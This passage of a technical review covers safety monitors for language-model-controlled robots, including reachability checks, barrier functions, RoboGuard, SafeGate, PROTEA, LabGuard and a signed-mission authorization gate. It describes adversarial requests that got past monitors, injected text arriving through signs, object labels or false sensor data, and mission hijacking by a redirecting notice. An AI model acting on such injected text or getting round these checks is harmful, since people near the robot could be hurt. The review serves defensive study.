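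Nesti and colleagues make the same point about Simplex in general. One bad command can carry a system out of the recoverable region between two checks, so the monitor has to test the predicted state as well as the current one. They left this prediction out of a second experiment, with a balancing pendulum, because computing time was limited. Nothing went wrong in their tests, but they advise designers to allow for the problem.

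Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, check a language model's commands with a simpler rule. A "move" command passes only if the lidar distance exceeds the commanded travel by at least a fixed margin in every direction near the robot's heading. The rule doesn't include speed or delay, so the margin has to cover them. It also treats turning and stopping as inherently safe. That is reasonable for a compact wheeled robot, but one carrying a long parcel could hit someone beside it as it turns.

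### Checking every place the robot could end up

The stopping formula covers only straight-line motion. To check a plan with turns and several steps, engineers can use *reachability analysis*, which computes every state the robot could be in after a series of commands, given the uncertainty in its starting position and movement. Suppose the delivery robot plans to drive at 1 m/s for half a second. If its speed may be off by 5% and its starting position by 2 cm, it will end up between 45.5 and 54.5 cm ahead. A wall at 54 cm rules the plan out, even though the robot would most likely stop at 50 cm.

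The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so engineers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. This approximation can cause unnecessary rejections but not missed collisions.

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, applied this to robots that OpenAI's GPT-4o controlled. The model received the robot's position, the lidar distances and the distance to the goal as text, and it proposed a short series of forward speeds and turning rates. The researchers didn't write equations for the robot's motion. They recorded 600 steps of noisy movement in an empty space and used the data to bound how the robot might move. When an obstacle was near, a safety layer checked each plan:

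1. It computed the reachable set for every step of the plan.
2. It tested whether any of these sets overlapped an obstacle.
3. If one did, the layer adjusted the speeds and turning rates in the direction that reduced the overlap, then checked the plan again.
4. If it found no safe version within one time step, the robot fell back on its previous safe plan, which ended in a stop.

The proof works by induction. The robot begins in a safe state and can stay there by braking. At each later step, either the new plan passes the check or the previous safe plan is still available, and both plans end with the robot at rest.

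Hafez and colleagues tested the design on a simulated TurtleBot3 in two environments and on a JetRacer, a small physical vehicle, in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras. They report no collisions but don't state the number of runs. On the TurtleBot3, one check took 0.04 s with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 s with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. The robot could pass within 0.1 m of an obstacle, compared with 0.5 m for a filter that looked only one step ahead. That filter needed less computation but failed to prevent some collisions.

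The researchers did not test false text, but the safety layer works only with numbers, and the proof does not depend on why the model proposed a dangerous plan. The layer does not protect against a planner that stalls. The researchers had to set a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s in GPT-4o's prompt to keep it from proposing a speed of zero.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* expresses how safe the robot's state is as a single number, *h*. The *safe set* consists of all states *x* for which this number isn't negative:

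safe set = {*x* : *h*(*x*) ≥ 0}

A safe command *u* must not let *h* fall too fast. If *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes under that command, and *α* is a positive constant that the designer chooses, the condition is:

*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

The condition lets *h* fall quickly well inside the safe set, where *h* is large, but does not let it fall at the edge, where *h* is zero. A robot that starts inside the set therefore stays inside. *h* is a valid barrier function only if the robot has at least one command that meets the condition in every state of the set.

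For the delivery robot, *h* can be the gap *d* to a stationary obstacle minus the braking distance, leaving out the reaction delay to keep the example short:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

The command *u* is now the robot's acceleration, with negative values for braking. Since the gap shrinks at speed *v*, the condition works out as:

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

For example, suppose a robot is moving toward a wall at 1 m/s, its maximum deceleration is 2 m/s², and *α* is 2 per second. At 1 m from the wall, *h* is 0.75 and the robot may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At 0.5 m, *h* is 0.25 and the robot must brake at 1 m/s² or harder. At 0.25 m, *h* is zero and the robot must brake fully. Full braking satisfies the condition throughout the safe set, so this *h* is valid.

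A *safety filter* uses the condition to correct the planner's command. It chooses the permitted command closest to the proposed one:

choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*(planner)‖², subject to *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*α* *h*(*x*)

When the robot is 0.5 m from the wall and the planner proposes holding its speed, the proposed acceleration is zero. The nearest permitted value is −1 m/s², so the filter makes the robot brake gently. If the planner had proposed −1.5 m/s², the filter would leave the command unchanged.

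When the filter must choose both speed and steering, it has to solve a small optimisation problem in each cycle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the difficulties. The problem takes a convenient form, a quadratic programme, if the command enters the equations of motion linearly. For other robots, it is hard to guarantee that the solver will finish in time. Motor limits or conflicting constraints can also leave no permitted command, so the filter still needs a fallback.

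### Switching compared with filtering

*Permissiveness* is the freedom that a safety mechanism leaves to the planner. A filter can restrict the planner earlier than Simplex does, even though it changes a command only as much as necessary and Simplex replaces it entirely. When the delivery robot approaches the wall at a steady 1 m/s, the filter starts to slow it at 0.75 m. A Simplex monitor with the 0.47 m rule would let it continue for another 28 cm and then brake as hard as possible. A larger *α* would make the filter act later and more abruptly.

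How freely Simplex lets the complex controller run depends on how much of the recoverable region engineers can prove to be recoverable. They can compute that region in advance, as Yang, Islam and colleagues do in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, using functions closely related to the barrier functions above. They can also do part of the computation while the system is running. *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combined both approaches on an inverted pendulum and more than doubled the verifiable region, so the complex controller could run more often.

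Both methods can cause *chattering*, which is rapid switching back and forth in control. Jäger and colleagues note that near the edge of the safe set, tiny fluctuations can switch a filter's constraint on and off, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Simplex would have the same problem if the monitor returned control as soon as the robot re-entered the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues prevented this on their pendulum with an instability index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated region. The fallback controller took over at 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. This gap between thresholds, called *hysteresis*, reduces chattering but delays the return to the high-performance controller.

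Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for robots with limited computing power, based on a literature review rather than a direct comparison. The choice also matters when the planner reads unauthenticated input, because a filter follows the planner as closely as safety allows, even when the planner is acting on false text. Simplex takes control from the planner for a time, and the monitor can require a person's approval before returning it, as on Nesti and colleagues' rover.

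### When the motion model is wrong

The guarantees hold only if the monitor's model of the robot's motion is accurate enough. Jäger and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot built for urban navigation tasks such as parcel delivery. They injected faults that reversed the steering, and the monitor had to hand control to one of two simple path-following controllers before the robot strayed more than 1 m from its path.

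In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof, looking one 50-millisecond control cycle ahead was enough for the monitor to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the physical robot, the same lookahead failed badly. The table combines results for three circular paths and three arrangements of the fallback controllers, with totals calculated from the paper's figures.

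| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation from the path | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 250 ms | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 500 ms | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 750 ms | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out wheel slip, the delay before the motors respond and the limits on acceleration. Having the controller look further ahead made up for these omissions, but the researchers found how far by trial and error, so the proof no longer covers the setting they used. With zero violations in 70 interventions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence.

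A neural network then drove the robot along a realistic urban route while the monitor looked 600 ms ahead. In three runs the robot strayed at most 0.41 m, and the monitor intervened briefly once per run on average. This is encouraging, but 600 ms lies between a look-ahead time that had failed and one that hadn't.

The delivery robot's stopping rule is just as sensitive. If a wet floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², its stopping distance grows from 0.35 m to 0.60 m. Nesti and colleagues had to set their speed limits by experiment because their rover slid on the corridor floor.

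Hardware can also fail during operation, which changes how the robot moves. To handle such failures, *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) has the monitor switch controllers when it detects too much uncertainty in the robot's behaviour, as well as when the robot nears the edge of the recoverable region.

### When the sensors miss something

A monitor can't keep the robot away from an obstacle that its sensors don't detect. A horizontally scanning lidar may miss a table edge above its beam or a staircase going down, and its beam can pass through glass. False distance readings, as in Dorzhiev's sensor-context test, would also mislead the monitor.

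Hafez and colleagues' proof assumes that the robot detects every obstacle instantly and that no obstacle moves, but people move. If someone walks towards the delivery robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 0.9 m in the 0.6 s the robot needs to stop from 1 m/s. The robot must therefore begin its stop when the person is 1.25 m away, rather than 0.35 m, to be at rest before they meet.

Moving people also affect how often the monitor must run. Hafez and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o could produce at most 1.5 plans a second. At that rate, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 67 cm between plans, and a monitor that ran only when a new plan arrived could miss someone who stepped out in the meantime. Even a fast monitor can't prevent a collision if the robot is already too close to stop when a person comes round a corner, so the robot has to slow down before it reaches places where it can't see far enough ahead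 to stop in time.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

The remaining assumption is that the fallback controller can reach a safe state. Hafez and colleagues assume that the robot can brake to a stop and stay stopped indefinitely. This is reasonable for a wheeled robot on a level floor, but on a ramp the robot needs brakes that hold without power.

A humanoid needs motor power to stay upright. If its weight is centred a metre above its feet and it is leaning by 2° when the power goes, it will be leaning by about 23° a second later, even if its joints stay rigid. In practice, its knees and hips may fold first. An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore drop the robot onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A four-legged robot has a wider base but may also collapse when its joints lose power.

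In 1995, Sha and colleagues designed the separate safety controller for equipment that isn't *fail-safe*, meaning that a fault can leave it in a state that causes damage. An upright pendulum is the simplest example. Nesti and colleagues' fallback controller had to keep one balanced, and the monitor checked the pendulum every 2 ms, compared with every 100 ms for the rover.

A humanoid's fallback controller would similarly have to keep the robot balanced, perhaps by taking a step, and lower it into a crouch before cutting the power. This requires the battery, motors, joint sensors and balancing software. They all become part of the *trusted computing base*, the components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. That makes the fallback much harder to verify than a brake.

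The best safe state can also depend on the situation, as it did for the robot carrying a hot pan. Engineers could provide several fallback controllers and let the monitor choose one that can still succeed, but switching between them can introduce new faults. In Jäger and colleagues' experiment, all three violations at 500 ms occurred in the setup that switched between two fallback controllers. Neither controller violated the limit when used alone.

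### Harms that depend on meaning

A monitor that checks only distance and speed can miss more than a misdirected parcel. A robot arm makes much the same movement whether it pours water or drain cleaner into a kettle. Opening a door may be helpful or a breach of security, depending on who is on the other side. The harm in such cases depends on what an object is, who owns it or who gave permission, and none of this shows in the robot's motion.

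Engineers can guard against some of these harms with physical limits. They can mark fire exits on a map as places where the robot mustn't stop and limit how hard a gripper squeezes. A controller could use a temperature sensor to keep the robot farther from people whenever it carries something hot. But someone has to foresee each hazard and find a measurement that reveals it.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a *symbolic–physical gap*. The system must turn sensor readings into concepts such as "pedestrian" to reason about them, then turn its decisions into movements, and it can lose information at each step. They propose using Simplex to supervise the robot's physical behaviour, with explicit descriptions of objects and their relationships in the layers above it. A distance sensor can detect something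 80 cm away, but to apply a rule about hot pans and children, the monitor must also be able to tell a child from a chair.

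## Can a monitor judge context without reading the untrusted text?

A language model could supply the context that a distance sensor lacks, but it may repeat the planner's mistake if it reads the same misleading text. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a monitor designed to avoid this. RoboGuard works at the decision gate and contains a second language model that never receives the user's request.

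### How RoboGuard checks a plan

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes safety rules in English and lists the actions the robot can take. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. While the robot operates, its mapping software keeps the world model up to date as a graph. The graph contains regions the robot can drive to and objects such as people and chairs. Its links show which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object.
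3. The second language model receives the rules, the list of actions and the graph, all as text.
4. It reasons through each rule step by step and writes constraints that fit the current scene, for example a ban on entering a construction area.
5. An ordinary program combines the constraints into an *automaton*, a set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. It then runs the planner's proposed actions through the automaton one by one.
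6. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise the program returns the constraints in place of the plan.

The language model thus decides what the robot mustn't do in this scene, and the program decides whether the plan complies.

### One rule in temporal logic

RoboGuard writes its constraints in *linear temporal logic*, which extends ordinary true-or-false logic with the order of events. G means "always", F means "now or at some later point", ! means "not", and → means "if ... then". For the delivery robot, a rule against blocking the fire exit in the lobby could become:

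G( goto(lobby) → F !goto(lobby) )

RoboGuard's instructions to its second model recommend this form for rules about blocking a place: whenever the plan contains the step "go to the lobby", a different step must follow at some point.

The matching automaton has two states. It starts in "clear", which is accepting. The action "go to the lobby" moves it to "blocking", which isn't accepting, and any other action moves it back to "clear". Two plans with the same steps in a different order get different verdicts:

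- **Accepted:** go to the lobby, then go to room 214. The automaton moves from clear to blocking to clear.
- **Rejected:** go to room 214, then go to the lobby. The automaton stays in clear, moves to blocking, and ends there.

If a stranger had told the planner that robots now park in the lobby, the second plan would still fail, because neither the stranger's claim nor the planner's reasoning enters the automaton.

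### What the tests measured

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o and used GPT-4o as the second model too. They took seven kinds of harmful request, such as blocking an emergency exit or driving into a person, and phrased each in ten ways. They ran all 70 requests in three types of simulated environment, for 210 trials per test. The table shows how often a harmful plan got through.

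| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, plain harmful requests | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, strongest adversarial requests prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Simulation, requests adapted to RoboGuard's verdicts | not tested | 2.5% |
| Simulation, requests adapted using its internal state and the world model | not tested | 5.2% |
| Physical robot, strongest requests prepared in advance | 100% | 0% |

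The physical trials tested 35 harmful requests on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and produced no failures. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8%, and none of the requests had been adapted to RoboGuard. The researchers say the physical result was better than the simulated one because they could create harder scenes in simulation.

The failures came from the second model, which had left out a constraint or written a wrong one. Some scenes, for example, required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In simulated office buildings, 4.3% of harmful plans got through when the model reasoned step by step before writing its constraints, and 12.8% when it wrote them directly. Making the model's output more random raised the failure rate to 25.7% without reasoning, but had no effect when the model reasoned first.

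RoboGuard let through all ten safe tasks, both in simulation and on the physical robot. The tasks included inspecting a plant, counting chairs and finding a lost computer, but none required the robot to approach anyone, which is an important gap for a delivery robot. In the paper's printed examples, the second model bans the robot from any region where a person is standing, to avoid a collision. Because this model doesn't receive the request, it can't make an exception for a harmless delivery, so the same ban would keep a parcel from reaching an occupied office.

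The designer can supply some of the missing context by choosing different rules. For a disaster-response robot, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped RoboGuard's privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. The robot could then do tasks such as triaging the people in a building, and the failure rate under adversarial requests still fell from 97.5% to 2.5%.

### What the theorem guarantees

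Ravichandran and colleagues also prove a theorem about the checking program. If *φ* stands for all the generated constraints joined by "and", then:

for every proposed plan *p*, RoboGuard's output satisfies *φ*

The automaton accepts a plan only if it satisfies *φ* and otherwise outputs *φ* itself, so the planner can propose anything without weakening the guarantee. But safety still depends on whether *φ* matches what the designer intended.

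A simple bound shows how much this leaves open:

P(harm) ≤ P(world model wrong) + P(constraints wrong for that world model) + P(robot's behaviour differs from what the check assumed)

The theorem removes a possible fourth term, the chance that a plan breaks the constraints and gets through anyway. In the simulations, the researchers supplied the map, so the first term was close to zero. The failure rates of 2.3% and 5.2% therefore mainly reflect the second term.

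The fire-exit rule shows how a constraint can look right and still be wrong. Suppose the planner proposes going to the lobby and then announcing that the parcel has arrived. If announcements count as steps, the automaton returns to "clear" and accepts the plan, even though the robot is still standing in front of the exit. This happens because the formula describes the robot's actions rather than its location, which is what the designer cared about. Even a formula about location would set no deadline, so "at some later point" could mean an hour later.

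A ban on a destination has a similar weakness, because RoboGuard's "go to" action works out its own route and the published algorithm checks only the destination. A ban on a corridor under repair would stop the robot from choosing that corridor as its destination but not from driving through it to room 214. The "inspect" action also moves the robot, to the region where the object is. Engineers could address this by expanding each action into the places it will take the robot through and checking each one.

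None of these plans contradicts the theorem, because each one satisfies the constraints as written.

### How untrusted text gets back in

Keeping the user's request from RoboGuard's second model blocks only one route for false instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots that use foundation models, lists text in the robot's surroundings as another. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for such robots, adds speech transcripts, the robot's memory and messages from other AI agents. Any of these can reach the second model if it ends up in the world model.

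Untrusted text can reach the second model through object labels. RoboGuard's object detector adds objects to the graph, and the second model receives their names as text. A detector that can choose only from a fixed list of names can at worst choose the wrong one, but a system that copies the words printed on a box into the label passes those words to the second model.

Inspection is another way that untrusted text could influence what the second model receives. When the planner inspects an object, it writes a question, and a vision-language model answers it from the camera image. The answer can lead to an update of the graph, so a sign in the image could affect the text passed to the second model. The planner also influences the answer by choosing the question. The paper doesn't describe a filter on the answers.

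Untrusted data can do two kinds of damage. The simpler kind is a false fact. If a corridor is wrongly recorded as clear, as in the earlier example, RoboGuard would have no basis for a constraint about a person standing there. In one of the physical trials, the map contained no people at first, even without an attack on it, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore and added a constraint only after the robot had found someone. An attacker who could send false sensor data, as in Dorzhiev's sensor-context test, might keep such a person off the map.

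The other kind of damage occurs when the second model treats a label as an instruction. It might then drop a constraint unrelated to the labelled object. A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness, because an odd label wouldn't match anything.

Ravichandran and colleagues didn't test either case. All their attacks came through the user's request, and even the testers who could see the world model couldn't alter it. The researchers acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate world model and that a severely compromised one would cause safety failures. RoboGuard's information isolation is therefore partial. Using GPT-4o for both the planner and the second model also creates a risk of common-cause failure.

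Designers can limit how much untrusted input influences the monitor by giving it its own map, which the planner can't edit, and by restricting the map's labels to a fixed list of object types. But this also removes some of the context the monitor was supposed to use. For example, a sign that reads "wet floor" would appear on the map only as "sign".

### Three other divisions of labour

Other recent monitors divide the work differently. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh et al., 2026) presents SafeGate, which examines a command before the planner acts on it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) presents a monitor designed for planners that an attacker may already have compromised. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji et al., 2026) turns written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions.

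| Monitor | What it receives | What decides | When it checks | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | Designer's rules, world model, proposed plan | A language model writes constraints, and an automaton applies them | Before a plan runs, and again as the map changes | Harmful plans that got through, in simulation and on a robot |
| SafeGate | User's command, scene, details of the person served, robot's abilities | A language model lists hazards, and fixed rules give the verdict | Before planning, before the plan runs, and around each action | Safe and unsafe commands accepted |
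| PROTEA | Each proposed action, relevant objects, earlier actions | A language model | Before each action | Harmful plans detected, and false alarms |
| LabGuard | Laboratory rules in advance, then the proposed action and live laboratory state | Compiled checks, with no language model | At each control step | Unsafe scenarios caught, in simulation |

SafeGate's language model receives the user's command because Obi and colleagues want to catch hazards in the command itself. The model lists possible hazards, estimates how severe and preventable each one is, and notes any missing information. Software then matches the hazards to human-written templates, each with conditions for preventing that type of hazard. Under fixed rules, SafeGate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, and requests help if it lacks critical information or has no template for a hazard.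 In most other cases it authorises the command, then checks the plan and each action against the templates' conditions.

These rules always give the same verdict for the same hazard report, but a language model that has read the untrusted command writes that report. Authorisation is the default, so if the model leaves out a hazard, no rule applies to it and the command goes ahead. Obi and colleagues describe no tests in which someone tried to influence the hazard report.

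On its own benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate accepted 92.8% of the safe ones and none of the 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o, judging the same commands in a single step, also accepted no unsafe ones, but accepted only 51.8% of the safe ones and asked for clarification on the rest. SafeGate's structure therefore seems to reduce needless caution. But it asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o.

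Obi and colleagues also found that RoboGuard accepted 74.7% of the safe commands and 39% of the unsafe ones. In a household simulator, it authorised 28 of 30 hazardous tasks, while SafeGate authorised none. These results look very different from those in RoboGuard's own evaluation, partly because the tests cover different hazards. Many of the SafeGate tasks are dangerous because information is missing, such as what a bottle contains, and RoboGuard has no way to request it. Obi and colleagues also describe the constraint-based systems in their comparison as using constraints written in advance, but RoboGuard is designed to generate its constraints from the scene, so it is unclear how closely they reproduced the original system. All 30 simulated tasks were hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would have got a perfect score. They report only qualitative results for SafeGate on a physical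 robot.

PROTEA addresses harm that builds up over several steps. Popular Science gives the example of a robot that throws away a cardboard box, which is harmless unless the robot put someone's medication in it earlier. PROTEA's judge therefore receives the history of the plan. After the judge approves each action, another call to a language model predicts how the objects have changed, and the judge uses this prediction to assess the next action. Because the changes are predicted rather than measured, an early mistake can affect every later verdict.

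Altaweel and colleagues tested the judge on household plans, some of which contained harmful steps they had inserted. They measured *recall*, the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and *precision*, the share of flagged plans that were actually harmful. When Grok-3-mini judged each plan as a whole, its recall was 95.5% and its precision 92.9%. When it judged one action at a time, its recall was still 94.6%, but its precision fell to 68.9%, so nearly a third of its alarms were false. The false alarms from models judging this way included wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels. Harmful plans would be much rarer in a real home than in the dataset, so an even larger share of alarms would be false.

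Judging step by step did help some weaker models. Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of the harmful plans when it judged them whole, and its recall rose substantially with PROTEA. The value of giving the judge more context thus depends on the model, and Altaweel and colleagues recommend different methods for different models.

LabGuard uses a language model only to translate each written rule into a fixed format that specifies the substances, the actions, the condition to check and the response. A compiler then turns this into ordinary code. For example, a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach becomes a check that blocks the robot from pouring one into a container that holds the other. Nothing anyone says in the laboratory can change this check while the robot is working, though a mislabelled bottle could still defeat it.

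However, LabGuard caught only 41 of 70 unsafe scenarios in a replay. With perfect translations of the rules, it would have caught 54. The other 16 needed types of check that it doesn't have, such as tracking reactions that give off heat. It also raised false alarms in 7 of 30 safe scenarios. The paper's headline result, a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, compares checks from an untrained translation model with checks from the full LabGuard translator, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a monitor to a robot that had none. All these tests were in simulation.

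### Context against predictability

In an earlier design, *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 translated a designer's English rules into temporal logic, and experts verified the formulas before the robot used them. An automaton blocked any action that would violate a formula, and a language model explained the violation to the planner so that it could try something else.

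In simulated household tasks with up to five rules, the robot never broke a rule when the automaton used formulas that experts had verified. With unverified formulas, the robot followed the rules in 84% of navigation trials and 94% of trials that also involved handling objects. When the planner received the rules only in its prompt, the figures were between 54% and 62%. The 100% result depended on the simulator providing perfect information about the robot and its surroundings.

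RoboGuard's constraints can adapt to a scene that the designer never saw, but expert review is impractical because an expert would have to verify a new formula each time the scene changed, such as when a person walked into a room.

Fixed checks miss whatever their designers didn't foresee, as LabGuard did in 16 scenarios, so there is a case for adding a second language model. But Kim and colleagues warn that language-model judges can hallucinate and be manipulated, and that they perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. Fixed rules give the same answer to the same input, and engineers can review and test them before the robot goes into service.

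A monitor can use both if the second model is only able to add restrictions:

*φ* = *φ*(fixed) ∧ *φ*(context)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a plan must satisfy both the fixed rules that experts have reviewed and the constraints that the second model writes for the current scene. The second model can't permit anything the fixed rules forbid, whatever text reaches it. A false label could still make it omit a contextual constraint, leaving only the fixed rules to protect people, or add an unnecessary one that makes the robot refuse a harmless delivery. In RoboGuard as published, the English rules don't change during operation, but the second model writes every constraint that the automaton enforces, so none of those constraints is fixed.

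Designers can apply the same principle at the action gate. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns safety instructions in ordinary language into limits on a navigation robot's position and movement, then adjusts the robot's planned path to stay within them. For the delivery robot, engineers could fix a minimum clearance of half a metre around people and let a language model raise it to up to two metres, for instance when the robot is carrying hot coffee. False text could then make the robot take a long detour or wait for a corridor to clear, but it couldn't reduce the clearance below half a metre.

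## How can a robot tell an observation from an authorised instruction?

A delivery can go wrong even when every movement is safe. Suppose the robot is carrying the receptionist's parcel to room 214 when its camera captures a printed notice redirecting deliveries to room 220. The planner treats the notice as a change of order and sends the robot there. On the way, the robot keeps its distance from people and stays within its speed limit.

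An action gate would not stop the plan, because it checks only the robot's movement. A decision gate such as RoboGuard would reject the plan only if one of its constraints put room 220 off limits. In *AuthGuard-R*, published in September 2026, Chepuri and Srivastava call this *safety-compliant mission hijacking*. The robot can carry out the plan and the safety monitor accepts it, but the plan contains at least one action the operator never approved. Their example is a hospital robot that takes medicine to the wrong nurse station.

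Even if the robot could find out whether the notice was malicious, out of date or correct, it still wouldn't know where to take the parcel. According to the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), the system must decide whether information has the authority to change what the robot does. Whoever put up the notice may be right that room 214 is closed and still have no authority over the receptionist's parcel.

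### A mission that the operator signs

AuthGuard-R adds an *authorization gate*, a check that a proposed action lies within what an authenticated person has approved. The approval takes the form of a signed mission, which the system prepares before the robot sets off:

1. The operator makes a request in ordinary language.
2. A program turns the request into separate fields, including the robot's identity, the permitted actions, objects and regions, limits on quantities such as speed, and an expiry time. A language model may suggest the values, but fixed checks then look for missing or ambiguous fields.
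3. The operator reviews the fields and confirms them.
4. The system signs the mission with the operator's private key. A digital signature is a value calculated from the key and the exact contents of the mission. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it, and changing a single field makes the verification fail.

Each mission also contains a *nonce*, a number used only once, so the gate can refuse a mission the robot has already completed. This works only if the record of completed missions survives a crash. If the system restored an earlier copy of that record, an old mission could become valid again.

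Every value that reaches the planner carries a provenance label, such as "operator", "trusted sensor", "camera", "audio" or "model". For each field, a policy lists the sources that may set it. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor may set the destination, while the software that tracks the robot's position may update its current location. Text from a camera or microphone may describe the surroundings, but it can't change the mission. For example, a room number read from a sign keeps the label "camera" even if it is accurate, so it can't set the destination.

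Steinberg and Gal put a similar rule in a prompt, which told the planner to act only on audio that matched the registered operator's voice, so the planner itself had to enforce the rule. In AuthGuard-R, ordinary code enforces the labels after the planner makes its proposal.

The robot carries out an action *a* only if the authorization gate and a separate safety gate both accept it:

execute(*a*) = authorized(*a*, mission, state, time) ∧ safe(*a*, state)

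### The notice at the gate

For the delivery robot, the checks on the redirected plan could come out like this:

| Field | Signed mission | Planner's proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Receptionist's key | Same mission, unchanged | Pass |
| Expiry | 14:30 | Time now 14:10 | Pass |
| Robot | Robot 7 | Robot 7 | Pass |
| Action | Drive, hand over parcel | Drive | Pass |
| Object | The receptionist's parcel | The same parcel | Pass |
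| Destination | Room 214, set by the operator | Room 220, read by the camera | **Fail** |
| Speed | Up to 1 m/s | 0.8 m/s | Pass |

If any check fails, the gate rejects the action and returns a code giving the reason. The robot can then wait and ask the receptionist what to do.

Suppose she calls and learns that painters have closed room 214. She confirms a new version of the mission with room 220 as the destination. The system gives it a fresh signature and nonce and marks the old version as superseded. The planner can then propose the same drive to room 220, and this time the authorization gate accepts it. The safety gate still stops the robot if someone steps out of a doorway.

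Riskier actions can require more approvals. Entering a restricted area might require approval from a supervisor as well as the operator, and the supervisor's approval should cover only that area and that version of the mission.

### What the proof and the trials cover

Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who controls the planner and all the untrusted inputs has almost no chance of getting an unauthorised action past the gate:

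P(bypass) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)

A *hash collision* occurs when two different missions produce the same digital fingerprint, so that a signature for one would also be valid for the other. With standard cryptography, both probabilities are negligible.

The proof assumes that the gate's program is correct and its information about the robot is accurate. If the position software reports that the robot is at room 214 when it is outside room 220, the gate will approve a handover at the wrong door. The software that converts the planner's output into fields must also be correct, because the gate checks only those fields.

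In a preliminary test, Chepuri and Srivastava used two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller open model Qwen2.5 7B. In each of 240 trials, the planner received a genuine mission together with false text attributed to an untrusted channel, such as the camera or microphone. Claude proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 of these actions.

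The results also show that a narrow test of the planner could be misleading. Claude chose the wrong object in 17 of its 23 failures, and only one failure involved a changed goal, such as a different destination. A developer who tested only false destinations would have thought that Claude almost never failed.

The gate's perfect score is less informative than it looks, because a program can easily compare two room numbers. Writing the mission correctly is harder, and the researchers found a failure there. In an early run, a planner proposed returning to base, which the mission was supposed to allow only when the battery was low. Nobody had encoded that condition, so the gate accepted the action. Once the researchers added it, the gate rejected the same action. The paper doesn't state whether this case is among the 109.

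The test software also assigned the provenance labels, so the trials don't show whether a real robot's vision and speech software could keep the right label on each value until it reached the gate.

In a smaller test, the researchers wrote eleven unauthorised actions that were physically safe. The safety gate alone accepted all eleven, as intended. With the authorisation gate added, the system rejected all eleven and still accepted all seven legitimate actions. But with only seven legitimate actions tested, a system that wrongly rejects about 35% of such actions would still have a 5% chance of accepting all seven.

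No robot, simulated or physical, carried out any of these actions. Chepuri and Srivastava leave the full loop of planning, movement and feedback for future work, along with long tasks, replanning when the surroundings change, and combining their gate with a monitor such as RoboGuard.

### Checking a voice before transcription

A signature made on a phone or tablet is strong evidence that someone with the operator's key approved the mission. If the robot takes spoken orders, the approval is only as reliable as the evidence of who spoke, and software has to collect that evidence before it transcribes the speech. *Speaker verification* tests whether a voice matches a registered one. *Replay detection* tests whether the sound came from a live person or a loudspeaker, and *synthetic-speech detection* tests whether a computer generated it.

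In speaker verification, a neural network converts each utterance into a vector that summarises the voice. The software compares the stored vector **e** with the new one **t**:

score = (**e** · **t**) / (‖**e**‖ ‖**t**‖)

A speaker-verification system accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects the operator more often. Researchers usually report the *equal error rate* (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts strangers at the same rate as it rejects the operator.

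On clear English recordings from the media, one recent speaker-verification system had an equal error rate of 0.14%. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems under 11 kinds of condition, including distance, noise, accents and overlapping voices, and the best system averaged 9.96%. At that error rate, a robot that overheard 200 remarks a day from strangers would accept about 20 as the operator's voice and reject about one in ten of the operator's own orders.

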